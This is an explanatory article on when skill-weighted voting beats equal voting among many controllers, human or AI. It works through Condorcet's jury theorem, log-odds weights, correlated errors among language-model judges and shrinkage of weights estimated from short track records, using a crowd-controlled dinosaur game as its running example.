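# Weighting Votes by Estimated Skill: When It Beats Equal Voting Among Many Controllers, Human or AI

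## What does it mean to weight many controllers by skill?

Skill-weighted voting turns conflicting inputs from many people or machines into one decision. Each source gets a weight based on how often it seems to be right, and the option with the most total weight wins. Equal voting, which is simpler and much older, gives every source the same weight.

The choice between equal and skill-weighted voting comes up whenever several controllers steer one thing at once. Lesniak and Maistro (2022), in *Crowdsourcing Controller*, built a small example, a copy of the Chrome browser's dinosaur game in which a group of players steers a single dinosaur over a network. When an obstacle appears, some players press jump, some press duck and some press nothing, all at nearly the same instant, but the dinosaur can do only one thing. The system also counts a missing input as a vote, since some moments call for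 no command.

Suppose nine people are playing, and four choose to jump, three to duck and two to do nothing. If their votes count equally, the dinosaur jumps. Now suppose the three who chose to duck have a much better record than the others, so the system gives each of them a weight of 2 and everyone else a weight of 1. Ducking then has a total weight of 6, jumping 4 and doing nothing 2, so the dinosaur ducks. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether those three players really are better or have only looked better so far.

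The same problem also arises outside games. On crowd-work sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, a client sends one image to several workers and must choose one label. Researchers use panels of language models to judge text, and each panel must return one verdict. Some AI agents (programs that carry out a task step by step) also choose each step by vote. In the phone agent of *AppCopilot* (2025), several models each propose an action for the same screen, such as a tap or a key press, and the system carries out the kind of action proposed most often.

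### Voters, votes and scores

A **voter** is any person or AI model whose input counts. A **controller** is a voter whose input is a command to a running system. The **uniform majority** gives every voter one vote and picks the option with the most votes. With three or more options, the winner may have less than half the votes, as the four jumpers out of nine did, and the rule is then strictly called plurality. The **weighted majority** adds up the weights of the voters behind each option and picks the option with the largest total. If all the weights are equal, it gives the same result as the uniform majority.

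Both rules depend on knowing which inputs are votes for the same thing, which is trivial with three buttons but not with free text. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) describes an agent that samples many candidate next actions and carries out the one with the most support. On one benchmark of web tasks, success fell from 22.6% with a single candidate to 15.1% with twenty, probably because candidates with the same meaning were worded differently and split the vote. Weighting votes by skill does not fix this, since it does not identify which candidates mean the same thing.

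**Reliability** is the true probability that a voter's input is correct on a given kind of task. The same voter can be reliable on one kind and unreliable on another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of criminal cases in which witnesses seem honest but are lying. Someone who judges most cases well will presumably get these wrong more often than right. Similarly, a player may clear every low obstacle but misjudge the high ones. A single reliability figure for a voter is therefore an average over some mix of tasks and depends on that mix.

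A working system cannot observe reliability directly, so it uses a **reliability score**, which is an estimate of reliability from data. The score can be wrong by chance. A player who is right 70% of the time will still get five or fewer right out of ten about 15% of the time, and will then look no better than a coin toss. The score can also measure something other than reliability. In the dinosaur game, it rises when a player sides with most of the group and falls when the player does not, and the system never checks whether the dinosaur cleared the obstacle. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) estimates the reliability of language models from the pattern of their agreement, and warns that the fitted values need not equal the models' true chances of being correct.

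Whether weighting helps depends on how closely the estimated scores match voters' true reliabilities. The standard proofs about the best weights start from known reliabilities, but a real system has to use scores instead. If the scores are far off, weighting can do worse than equal voting, because an unreliable voter whose score is too high gets extra power over the outcome.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

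Equal votes have a famous argument in their favour. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published it in 1785. The theorem supposes that there is a correct answer, and it makes several assumptions about the voters, which *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out in a list much like this one:

- There are exactly two options, and every voter picks one of them.
- All voters are equally skilled: each is right with the same probability *p*.
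- Each voter is right more often than wrong, so *p* is above one half.
- The voters are independent, meaning that one voter's being right or wrong does not change the odds for any other.

Under these assumptions the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and it approaches certainty. For a group of *n* voters it is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

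which adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half the voters are right.

If three voters are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. A given pair is right while the third voter is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147, and there are three such pairs, which adds 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than a single voter, because two correct voters can outvote one who is wrong. With five such voters the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and with nine it is right 90.1% of the time. If three voters are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more such voters lowers that further.

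The limit to two options is the easiest assumption to relax. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a version for several options, by Christian List and Robert Goodin, in which a large enough group is still almost sure to be right. Each voter only has to be more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one, so a voter choosing between jumping, ducking and doing nothing can be right less than half the time and still help.

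When voters differ in skill, an equal vote can be less accurate than the best voter alone. Suppose that one voter is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another. Their majority is right 79.2% of the time, because the two weaker voters wrongly overrule the stronger one in 14.4% of cases and correct that voter's mistakes in only 3.6%. Ignoring the weaker pair would raise accuracy to 90%, and this amounts to a weighted majority with weights of 1, 0 and 0.

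### Why independence is the fragile assumption

Independence means that knowing one voter got a task wrong doesn't help predict whether the next voter did. This requires more than voters not talking to each other. A secret ballot stops people from copying, but they may still have heard the same misleading witness, learned the same bad method or sat in the same overheated room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these common causes of votes, and they usually push everyone in the same direction. In the dinosaur game, all the players watch the same obstacles, so an obstacle that looks lower than it is will fool many of them at once.

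Suppose three quarters of tasks are easy, and each voter is right 90% of the time on them, while the remaining quarter are misleading, and each voter is right only 10% of the time. Each voter's overall reliability is still 70%. If voters err independently within each kind of task, a majority vote among three of them is right 73.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% if their errors were independent across all tasks. Adding voters soon stops helping because a large crowd gets nearly all the easy tasks right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy approaches 75% but never exceeds it.

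The example also contains a difficulty that Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, showed to be general. The voters do better than a coin flip across all tasks, but their errors are linked. Looking only at the misleading tasks removes the link, but there the voters do much worse than a coin flip. Neither case satisfies both of Condorcet's premises, that voters err independently and that each is right more often than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who call independence "notoriously violated", proved a more modest theorem that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups, which seems suitably optimistic for groups of similar skill.

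Language models often make errors on the same cases. In the statistical model of *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), this leaves some error however large the committee grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models judge whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. If the models had erred independently, each with its own measured pattern of errors, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. The usual formula for the best weights also assumes independent errors, so a weighted vote has the same problem.

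### Questions of fact and questions of preference

Condorcet's theorem also assumes that one option is already correct before anyone votes. This assumption holds when doctors vote on whether a patient has a virus. But a judgment of taste may have no correct answer, and philosophers dispute whether moral judgments have one. Without a standard of correctness, "right 70% of the time" is meaningless, and so is any weight based on it.

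The standard can be looser than a single right answer. Either a short or a long jump will clear some of the dinosaur's obstacles, so Lesniak and Maistro had no list of correct commands to mark the players against. They compared voting rules by how long the dinosaur survived, which every player was trying to maximize. The standard can also be a human convention, such as how most people read a sentence. Kohli counted a model as right when it matched the majority of 100 human annotators.

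If the players instead have to choose between a route that leads to treasure and one that leads to a fight, a player with perfect timing knows no better than anyone else which the group would enjoy, so a reliability score earned by jumping doesn't justify giving that player more say. Many real decisions involve both facts and values. How much to spend on a health system depends partly on what the money would achieve and partly on what people value, and a weight earned on the factual part does not carry over to the rest. It may also be unclear which kind of question voters are answering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that voters in a presidential election could be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences.

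People can object to giving some citizens more power than others even when a question has a correct answer. The political philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people are more competent but rejects rule by the competent, because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt and those left out could rightly object. The first reason also applies to reliability scores. The second has little force against a panel of language models marking sentences, because no model is owed a say. It does apply if each model acts for a different person, because reducing a model's weight then reduces that person's influence.

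### Three comparisons to keep apart

A claim that skill weighting works can mean several things, depending on what the weighted vote was compared with. Rozza and colleagues put 1,560 questions, mostly multiple choice, to nine small language models, and they report enough figures to tell these meanings apart.

Whether weighting votes is worth the trouble depends on how much the voters differ in skill and how well the scores capture those differences. With one answer from each model, an equal vote was right on 63.0% of questions, while a vote with weights learned from agreement alone was right on 72.3%.

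*Weighted vote against the best single voter.* The best of the nine models scored 75.0% alone, higher than the weighted vote that had beaten equal voting by nine points. A weighted majority can always match its best voter by giving that voter more weight than all the others together, so a weighted vote that does worse than its best member has the wrong weights for those tasks. Linked errors are one likely reason here, since Rozza and colleagues found that the models agreed on wrong answers more often than they would if their errors were independent. The weighted vote did beat the best model, scoring 76.9%, when it could use eight sampled answers from each model on each question instead of one. This comparison shows whether the other voters are worth including, though picking the best voter in advance also requires an estimate of skill.

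The results from the nine models don't show how much of the theoretical gain from weighting survives when estimated scores replace voters' true reliabilities. In the one-answer vote, weights fitted with an answer key gave 73.0%, and weights based on agreement alone gave 72.3%. The answer-key weights are also estimates, because they were fitted on a limited set of questions, so this small difference is between two methods of estimation, not between true and estimated weights. The true reliabilities are known only in a proof or a simulation, where the researcher sets them in advance.

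## If every voter's skill were known, what weights would be best?

When two options are equally likely and the voters err independently, the best weight for a voter is the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. A voter with reliability *p* gets the weight

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the **log-odds weight**. A weighted majority that uses it is right at least as often as any other way of combining the same votes. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, discovered the result separately while studying group decisions. Shapley and Grofman later learned that people in other fields already knew the mathematics. Among the earlier works they cite is a 1961 engineering thesis by William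 Pierce on making digital systems more reliable through redundancy.

### Deriving the log-odds rule

Suppose an obstacle is coming towards the dinosaur, and the correct command is either jump or duck. Before anyone votes, each is equally likely to be correct, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that each player is as likely to be right when the correct command is jump as when it is duck.

When a player with reliability *p* votes to jump, the probability of that vote is *p* if jumping is correct and 1 − *p* if ducking is correct, because the player would then be wrong. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, the vote multiplies the odds that jumping is correct by *p*/(1 − *p*). A vote to jump from an 80% player therefore multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a vote to duck from the same player divides them by 4.

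If the players err independently, the ratios for all of them multiply together. (If their errors are linked, this step fails, and Shapley and Grofman give examples in which no weighted majority is the best rule.) Let *A* be the set of players who voted to jump and *B* the set who voted to duck. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{jump is correct}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{duck is correct}\mid\text{votes})} = \prod_{i\in A}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\;\prod_{i\in B}\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

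Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

$$\ln(\text{odds that jump is correct}) = \sum_{i\in A} w_i - \sum_{i\in B} w_i, \qquad w_i=\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Jumping is more likely to be correct exactly when this number is positive, which happens when the players who voted to jump have the larger total weight. No rule can be more accurate overall than one that chooses the answer more likely to be correct for every pattern of votes.

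If one 80% player votes to jump and two 60% players vote to duck, jumping has a total weight of 1.386 and ducking has 0.811 (about 0.405 from each player), so the dinosaur should jump. The margin of 0.575 corresponds to odds of 1.78 to 1, or a 64% chance, that jumping is correct.

| Reliability | Odds of being right | Log-odds weight | Number of 60% voters with the same weight |
|---|---|---|---|
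| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 1.22 to 1 | 0.201 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.405 | 1 |
| 70% | 2.33 to 1 | 0.847 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.386 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.197 | 5.4 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.595 | 11.3 |

The weights rise steeply as a voter's accuracy approaches 100%. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy adds more weight than going from 50% to 90%, because it cuts the voter's errors to a tenth.

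### Two strong voters and three weak ones

Shapley and Grofman illustrate the rule with five independent voters, two of them right 90% of the time and three right 60%. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) report in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* that Grofman came up with this example first and that it prompted Shapley to work out the general theorem.

Each strong voter has a weight of 2.197 and each weak one 0.405. If the two strong voters agree, their combined weight is 4.394, and the three weak voters have only 1.216, so the strong pair wins. If the strong voters disagree, their weights cancel, and the majority of the weak voters decides.

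| The two 90% voters are | How often | Uniform majority is then right | Weighted majority is then right |
|---|---|---|---|
| both right | 0.81 | 0.936 | 1 |
| split | 0.18 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| both wrong | 0.01 | 0.216 | 0 |

The entries for the uniform majority come from the weak voters. When both strong voters are right, the group needs only one more correct vote, and at least one of the three weak voters supplies it with probability 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. When the strong voters split, at least two of the weak voters must be right, which has probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. When both strong voters are wrong, all three weak ones must be right, which has probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Multiplying by how often each case occurs gives

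$$\text{uniform: } 0.81\times0.936+0.18\times0.648+0.01\times0.216=0.877$$

$$\text{weighted: } 0.81+0.18\times0.648=0.927$$

A strong voter deciding alone is right with probability 0.900, which is higher than the equal vote's accuracy but lower than the weighted vote's.

The 60% voters help the group beat a single 90% voter by breaking ties between the two 90% voters. Without them, the second 90% voter adds nothing, because a coin toss would have to settle the strong pair's disagreements and accuracy would stay at 0.900. The three weak voters settle those disagreements correctly 64.8% of the time instead of 50%. Since the pair disagree in 18% of cases, this raises accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. An equal vote also uses the weak voters as tie-breakers, but it lets them overrule the strong pair when all three disagree with it, which is nearly always a mistake.

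### Different weights, same decisions

Shapley and Grofman call their logarithms natural, but the values they print are in base 10, so a voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.954 instead of 2.197. This changes none of their decisions, because changing the base of a logarithm multiplies every weight by the same constant. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) notes that such scaling leaves the rule unchanged.

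Even the proportions can vary a good deal. Weights affect a decision only by determining which groups of voters can outvote the rest, called winning coalitions in game theory. In the five-voter case, the optimal rule lets the two strong voters outvote the three weak ones when the strong voters agree, and follows the majority of the weak voters when the strong voters split. Any weight for the strong voters that is more than 1.5 times the weak voters' weight achieves this, so weights of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 produce the same decisions as the log-odds weights, where the ratio is 5.4. Shapley and Grofman also list an optimal set that gives the two equally skilled strong voters different weights, 0.32 and 0.20, and the weak voters 0.18, 0.16 and 0.15.

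If voters were weighted by their raw reliability, two voters with a reliability of 0.9 would only tie with three voters with a reliability of 0.6, because each group would have a total weight of 1.8.

Unlike other weights, log-odds weights work in every group. If one of the 90% voters leaves, weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1 let the three weak voters outvote the remaining strong one, and the group is right 86.4% of the time. Log-odds weights leave the decision to the strong voter, so the group is right 90% of the time. A voter's log-odds weight depends only on that voter's own reliability, so a system can assign it once and keep it as others join or leave. The voter's power still depends on who else is voting, because a weight that decides every vote in a weak group can have no effect on the result in a strong one.

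### When equal votes are already optimal

If all voters are equally skilled and better than chance, their log-odds weights are equal, and the uniform majority is the best rule. But exact equality isn't necessary. With an odd number of voters *n*, all better than chance, and two equally likely options, the uniform majority is optimal when

$$\text{total weight of the weakest } \tfrac{n+1}{2} \text{ voters} \;\ge\; \text{total weight of the strongest } \tfrac{n-1}{2} \text{ voters}$$

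The left side is the weakest majority that could form, and the right side is the minority that would oppose it. If that majority should win, so should every other majority. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* (1986) likewise states its conditions as inequalities between members' weights, which makes them easy to check.

For three voters, the condition is that the two weaker ones together outweigh the strongest. Shapley and Grofman give a case on each side of the line:

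- With reliabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the weights are 0.201, 0.405 and 0.847. The weaker two have 0.606 together, which is less than 0.847, so the best voter should decide alone. That gives an accuracy of 70%, while a uniform majority gives 67.3%.
- With reliabilities of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.70, the weights are 0.619, 0.405 and 0.847. The weaker two now have 1.024 together, so they should win when they agree. The uniform majority is optimal and gives 71.9%.

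Improving the weakest voter in the first group by ten points thus takes the 70% voter from sole control to an equal vote. The change is less drastic than it looks, because the best rule switches at the point where both rules are equally accurate. When the improving voter reaches about 60.9%, the uniform majority and the best voter alone are both right 70% of the time. Above that point, the uniform majority's advantage grows gradually.

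The same test shows how much voters' skills can differ before equal voting stops being optimal. In a group of five where three voters are each right 60% of the time, an equal vote remains optimal until the other two are each right about 64.8% of the time. Just above that threshold, weighting improves accuracy only slightly. If the stronger two are each right 70% of the time, an equal vote is right 75.0% of the time and the best weighted vote 76.2%. The five-point gap in the original example required two voters who were far better than the rest.

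Large groups may gain less from weighting votes. Grofman and colleagues reported, from unpublished work in progress, that optimal weights did not seem to improve much on simple majority when there were many voters. Condorcet's theorem may explain this, because an equal vote among many competent, independent voters leaves few errors for weighting to correct.

Even a group that counts votes equally can use the weights to help decide whom to admit. Suppose a group has an odd number of members, all better than chance, and is considering adding two more. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan prove in *Are Two Better than One?* that the addition makes an equal vote more accurate if the newcomers' combined log-odds weight exceeds that of any existing member. Two newcomers at 60% and 65% therefore improve a group of 70% voters, however large it is, although they lower its average skill.

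### Relaxing the assumptions

*Unequal prior odds.* If one option is more likely before anyone votes, the derivation starts from those odds instead of from 1 to 1. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, add a term to the total for the option whose prior probability is *a*:

$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

Suppose operators vote on whether an alarm signals a real fault, and only 10% of alarms do. The prior term is ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.197, so a single 90% operator who votes "fault" only brings the odds back to even. With nine 60% operators, at least eight would have to vote "fault" to make it the more likely answer. When operators are equally skilled, the best rule still counts their votes equally, but the less likely option needs more than a bare majority.

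If the prior is strong enough, even a unanimous vote against the favoured option cannot change the decision. For example, three voters who are each correct 60% of the time have a combined weight of 1.216, while a prior probability of 80% contributes 1.386.

Nitzan and Paroush also allow one mistake to be worse than another by adding the logarithm of the ratio of the two losses to the rule. If missing a real fault is nine times as bad as a false alarm, that term is ln 9 = 2.197, which cancels the prior term exactly, so the operators again decide by an ordinary weighted majority. This rule gives the best expected result, but it produces more false alarms.

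*Different errors for "yes" and "no".* An operator may catch nearly every real fault but also raise many false alarms. One reliability figure hides this, so Kontorovich and Avital (2024), in *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error*, describe each voter by two numbers. Sensitivity, *s*, is the probability of voting "yes" when "yes" is correct, and specificity, *t*, is the probability of voting "no" when "no" is correct. By the same application of Bayes' theorem, the voter's contribution to the total for "yes" is

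$$\ln\frac{s}{1-t}\ \text{ for a ``yes'' vote}, \qquad \ln\frac{1-s}{t}\ \text{ for a ``no'' vote}$$

If an operator catches 95% of faults but clears only 60% of false alarms, a "yes" vote should add ln(0.95/0.40) = 0.865 to the total and a "no" vote should add ln(0.05/0.60) = −2.485. The "no" gets almost three times as much weight because this operator rarely misses a fault. If faults and false alarms are equally likely, the operator is right 77.5% of the time. A single log-odds weight based on that accuracy, 1.237, would be too large for a "yes" and too small for a "no".

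In *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, Dietrich proves a similar result for inputs of any kind, not just votes, including a voter's degree of belief in an option.

*More than two options.* For *K* options, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the weight

$$w=\ln\frac{(K-1)\,p}{1-p}$$

They developed the formula for combining answers from language models. They assume the models err independently given the correct answer, and they shuffle the option labels at random so that each wrong label is equally likely. A voter's chance of choosing any particular wrong option is then (1 − *p*)/(*K* − 1), and dividing *p* by this gives the ratio inside the logarithm. With two options, the formula reduces to the ordinary log-odds weight.

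Extra options bring the weights closer in proportion. With two options, a 90% voter outweighs five 60% voters. With four, the weights are 3.296 and 1.504, so three 60% voters who agree should outvote the 90% voter. Independent voters who are wrong would usually scatter over the three wrong options, so their agreement is stronger evidence than in a choice between two. If one wrong option is especially tempting, the voters are no longer independent and their agreement means less.

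*Voters worse than chance.* A voter who is right half the time on a two-option question gets a weight of zero, so their vote has no effect. One who is right 30% of the time gets a weight of ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.847, so the best rule counts that voter's "yes" as evidence for "no". This could be a player who has mixed up the jump and duck keys. If the system knows about the mix-up, that player is as useful as one who is right 70% of the time.

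With *K* options, a voter's weight is negative only if their accuracy is below 1/*K*. A voter who is right 40% of the time on four-option questions has a weight of ln 2 = 0.693, although the two-option formula would give a negative weight. A vote from someone whose accuracy is below 1/*K* is evidence against the chosen option but doesn't indicate which of the others is correct.

### How accurate the best rule can be

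The log-odds weights settle which option to choose, but not how often the choice will be right. For small groups one can add up the cases, as with the five voters. For larger ones, Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, summarize the whole group in one number, the **committee potential**:

$$\Phi=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_i-\tfrac12\right)\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

A voter puts weight behind the correct option when right and behind the wrong option when wrong. The potential is half the average lead in weight that the correct option will have. Berend and Kontorovich prove that, for two equally likely options and independent voters of known reliability, the best rule's probability of error lies between these limits:

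$$\frac{3}{4\left[1+\exp\left(2\Phi+4\sqrt{\Phi}\right)\right]}\;\le\;P(\text{error})\;\le\;\exp\left(-\tfrac12\Phi\right)$$

The error is therefore small if and only if the potential is large. As a forecast for a particular group, the limits are very loose. The five voters have a potential of 1.88, which puts the error somewhere between 0.007% and 39%, while the actual figure is 7.3%. Kontorovich and Avital give a tighter lower limit and restate a tighter upper one from earlier work. For equally likely options, these are

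$$\tfrac12 R\,\exp\left(-\tfrac12\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}\right)\;\le\;P(\text{error})\;\le\;\tfrac12 R, \qquad R=\prod_{i=1}^{n}2\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

For the five voters they give a range of 3.4% to 16.9%.

The potential is more useful for comparing one very skilled voter with many mediocre ones. A 90% voter contributes 0.4 × 2.197 = 0.879 to it, and a 60% voter contributes 0.1 × 0.405 = 0.041. By this measure, one 90% voter is worth about 22 voters at 60%, though its weight is only 5.4 times as large. Six 60% voters can rightly overrule a 90% voter if they all agree, but they seldom do, and when they split, their votes largely cancel out. Without the 90% voter, an equal vote needs 41 independent 60% voters to pass 90% accuracy.

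Near chance, a voter's contribution to the group's potential shrinks with the square of the distance from 50%. One voter who is right 90% of the time adds as much potential as about 2,200 voters who are right 51% of the time. The contribution grows without limit as reliability approaches certainty, so a single near-perfect voter can make the whole group near-perfect. Berend and Kontorovich point out that Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for bounding errors in sums, doesn't capture this effect and can give an error estimate well above zero even for such a group. *Unsupervised Opinion Aggregation* (2023) likewise notes that when skills are reliably known, log-odds weights make the group's decision depend almost exclusively on the most competent experts.

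The potential also accounts for Condorcet's result about large crowds, since each new voter with the same reliability above 50% adds the same amount to it, so it grows without limit. The error may not fall to zero if each new voter is weaker than the last. Suppose the tenth voter's edge over a coin toss is a tenth of the first voter's, the hundredth voter's a hundredth, and so on. The contributions then shrink so fast that the potential never passes a fixed limit, and some error remains however many voters join.

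## What if the weights come from a short track record?

Estimated weights can make a group less accurate than an equal vote, even when someone has checked every past answer correctly. Suppose three voters are each right 70% of the time, and a system tests each of them on ten **gold tasks**, which are tasks whose right answers it already has. By luck they score 9, 7 and 6. The simplest method, called plug-in estimation, treats these fractions as the true reliabilities and puts them straight into the log-odds formula:

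$$\ln\tfrac{9}{1}=2.20,\qquad \ln\tfrac{7}{3}=0.85,\qquad \ln\tfrac{6}{4}=0.41$$

The second and third voters have a total weight of only 1.25, so the first voter decides every case alone. The group is then right 70% of the time, compared with 78.4% under an equal vote.

In 38% of such tests, at least one of the three voters gets 9 or 10 right. A lead of one correct answer can be enough for one voter to outvote the other two, since scores of 7, 6 and 6 give the first voter a weight of 0.847 and the other two a combined weight of 0.811. Across all the scores that ten tasks can produce, plug-in weights preserve majority rule only about 31% of the time, and the group's average accuracy is about 72%.

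Berend and Sapir note in *Between the expert and majority rules* that a group of three has only two weighted rules to choose from, following the best voter or following the majority. An error in the weights therefore does no damage until it switches the group from one rule to the other.

### Adding imaginary answers to each record

The usual remedy is to add imaginary answers, called pseudo-counts, to every voter's record. If voters of this kind are typically right about 70% of the time, the system might add 7 right answers and 3 wrong ones.

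| Score out of 10 | Plug-in weight | Record with pseudo-counts | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.20 | 16 right, 4 wrong | 1.39 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 14 right, 6 wrong | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 13 right, 7 wrong | 0.62 |

The two weaker records now have a total weight of 1.47, more than the strongest record's 1.39, so majority rule returns and accuracy goes back to 78.4%. Statisticians call this **shrinkage** because it pulls every estimate towards a common value. The pull weakens as real answers accumulate. A voter with 90 right out of 100 would get a weight of 2.01, close to the plug-in value.

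In *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier*, Berend and Kontorovich (2015) prove that a rule of this form is the best possible under certain conditions. Suppose each voter's reliability comes independently from a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for unknown probabilities, with parameters *α* and *β*. After *k* right answers out of *m*, the best weight is

$$\hat w=\ln\frac{\alpha+k}{\beta+m-k}$$

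The parameters act as the pseudo-counts, 7 and 3 in the example. The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds of the posterior mean, which is the average of the voter's possible reliabilities, weighted by how probable each is given the record.

When a voter's reliability *p* is uncertain, the vote's weight should be the log-odds of the average reliability rather than the average of the log-odds. Suppose a voter's reliability is equally likely to be 99% or 51%. The next vote is right with probability 75%, so it multiplies the odds by 3 and should get a weight of 1.10. Averaging the two log-odds weights gives 2.32, which would suit a voter with 91% reliability. The first method is correct because Bayes' theorem uses the voter's probabilities of being right and wrong, which are the average of *p* and the average of 1 − *p*.

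The size of the pseudo-counts also matters. In the 9-7-6 example, right and wrong pseudo-counts in a ratio of 7 to 3 must total more than about 8 to restore majority rule. Adding only one right and one wrong answer to each record would give weights of 1.61, 0.69 and 0.34, so the first voter would still decide alone. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) uses these smaller pseudo-counts to weight panels of AI judges, though with far longer records than ten answers.

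A designer can roughly estimate the right strength from the spread of the scores. If all the voters were 70% reliable, chance alone would give ten-task scores a variance of 2.1. The scores 9, 7 and 6 have a variance of 2.33, so they show almost no sign of a real difference in skill. Three scores are too few to establish whether the voters differ, but the comparison becomes informative with dozens of voters.

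### The price of refusing to weight

Always counting votes equally would avoid all of this, but it would give the earlier group with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 an accuracy of 79.2% instead of 90%. That loss of 10.8 percentage points is larger than the 8.4 points lost to bad weights in the 9-7-6 example. If these voters scored exactly 9, 6 and 6, the pseudo-counts of 7 and 3 would still give the strong voter more weight than the other two combined, 1.39 to 1.24.

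Scores on ten tasks hardly distinguish a group of three 70% voters from a group with one 90% voter and two 60% voters, where any of the three could be the strong one. The first group produces the scores 9, 7 and 6, in that order, with probability 0.65%, and the second does so with probability 0.72%. Someone who thought the two kinds of group equally likely beforehand would be right slightly more often by following the first voter (80.0%) than by following the majority (78.8%). The plug-in weights are therefore a mistake only if voters of this kind seldom differ much in skill.

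When skills vary widely, equal voting is seldom the best rule. Berend and Sapir report simulations by Nitzan and Paroush in which each voter's reliability was equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 100%. With three voters, following the best one was optimal 67.5% of the time and following the majority 32.5%. With five, an equal vote was optimal only 2.2% of the time. *The Optimality of the Expert and Majority Rules under Exponentially Distributed Competence* (Sapir, 1998) assumes a different spread of skill and finds that the corresponding figures for three voters are 75% and 25%. These figures show how often each rule is best but not how much it gains, and they apply only if someone knows who the best voter is.

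One compromise is to limit how unequal the weights can become. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, studies weights that contain measurement error but always stay between 1 and some ceiling, so nobody loses their vote. With three voters, any ceiling below 2 guarantees majority rule, which prevents the loss in the 9-7-6 group but gives up the whole gain in the other one.

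### Weights without a prior

Choosing pseudo-counts requires some idea of how skilled voters usually are. Berend and Kontorovich point out that without one, no rule is best for all possible reliabilities. The two groups above show why, since after scores of 9, 7 and 6 a rule has to follow either the first voter or the majority, and each choice is wrong for one of the groups. Berend and Kontorovich therefore analyse two rules that suit different amounts of data.

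For short records they propose a cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half:

$$\hat w_i=\hat p_i-\tfrac12$$

The cautious weight is proportional to the log-odds weight near 50% but never exceeds one half, whereas the plug-in formula gives infinite weight to a voter who gets one task right out of one. Even with the cautious weight, one voter can still decide alone. Scores of 9, 7 and 6 give weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, so the first voter outweighs the other two combined.

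The cautious rule's probability of error is at most

$$\exp\left[-\frac{8}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_i-\tfrac12\right)^2\right)^2\right]$$

even if each voter has answered only one gold task. This is mainly reassuring for large groups, since it takes about 235 voters at 70% to bring the limit down to 5%. The rule also cannot make full use of one outstanding voter. Even with the true reliabilities, two voters slightly above 75% would together outweigh a perfect one, and would be wrong together in about one case in 16. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that this loss of about 6 points is the worst possible.

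For longer records they return to the plug-in weights and work out how many gold tasks are enough. Let *ε* be the largest error that one will accept in any weight, and *δ* the accepted chance of exceeding it. A sufficient number of tasks *mᵢ* for each voter satisfies

$$m_i\,\min(p_i,\,1-p_i)\;\ge\;3\left(\frac{\sqrt{4\varepsilon+1}-1}{4}\right)^{-2}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}$$

If *ε* is also below 5 and below 2Φ/*n*, where Φ is the committee potential, then

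$$P(\text{error})\;\le\;\delta+\exp\left[-\frac{(2\Phi-\varepsilon n)^2}{8\Phi}\right]$$

Three 70% voters would each need about 3,750 gold tasks for every weight to fall within 0.3 of its true value with 95% probability. The condition is very conservative, since a normal approximation gives about 300, but it correctly shows what determines the number of tasks needed. For a good voter, the condition's left side is the expected number of mistakes in the record, so the best voters' weights, which matter most, take the longest to measure. A 99% voter needs 30 times as many tasks as a 70% voter.

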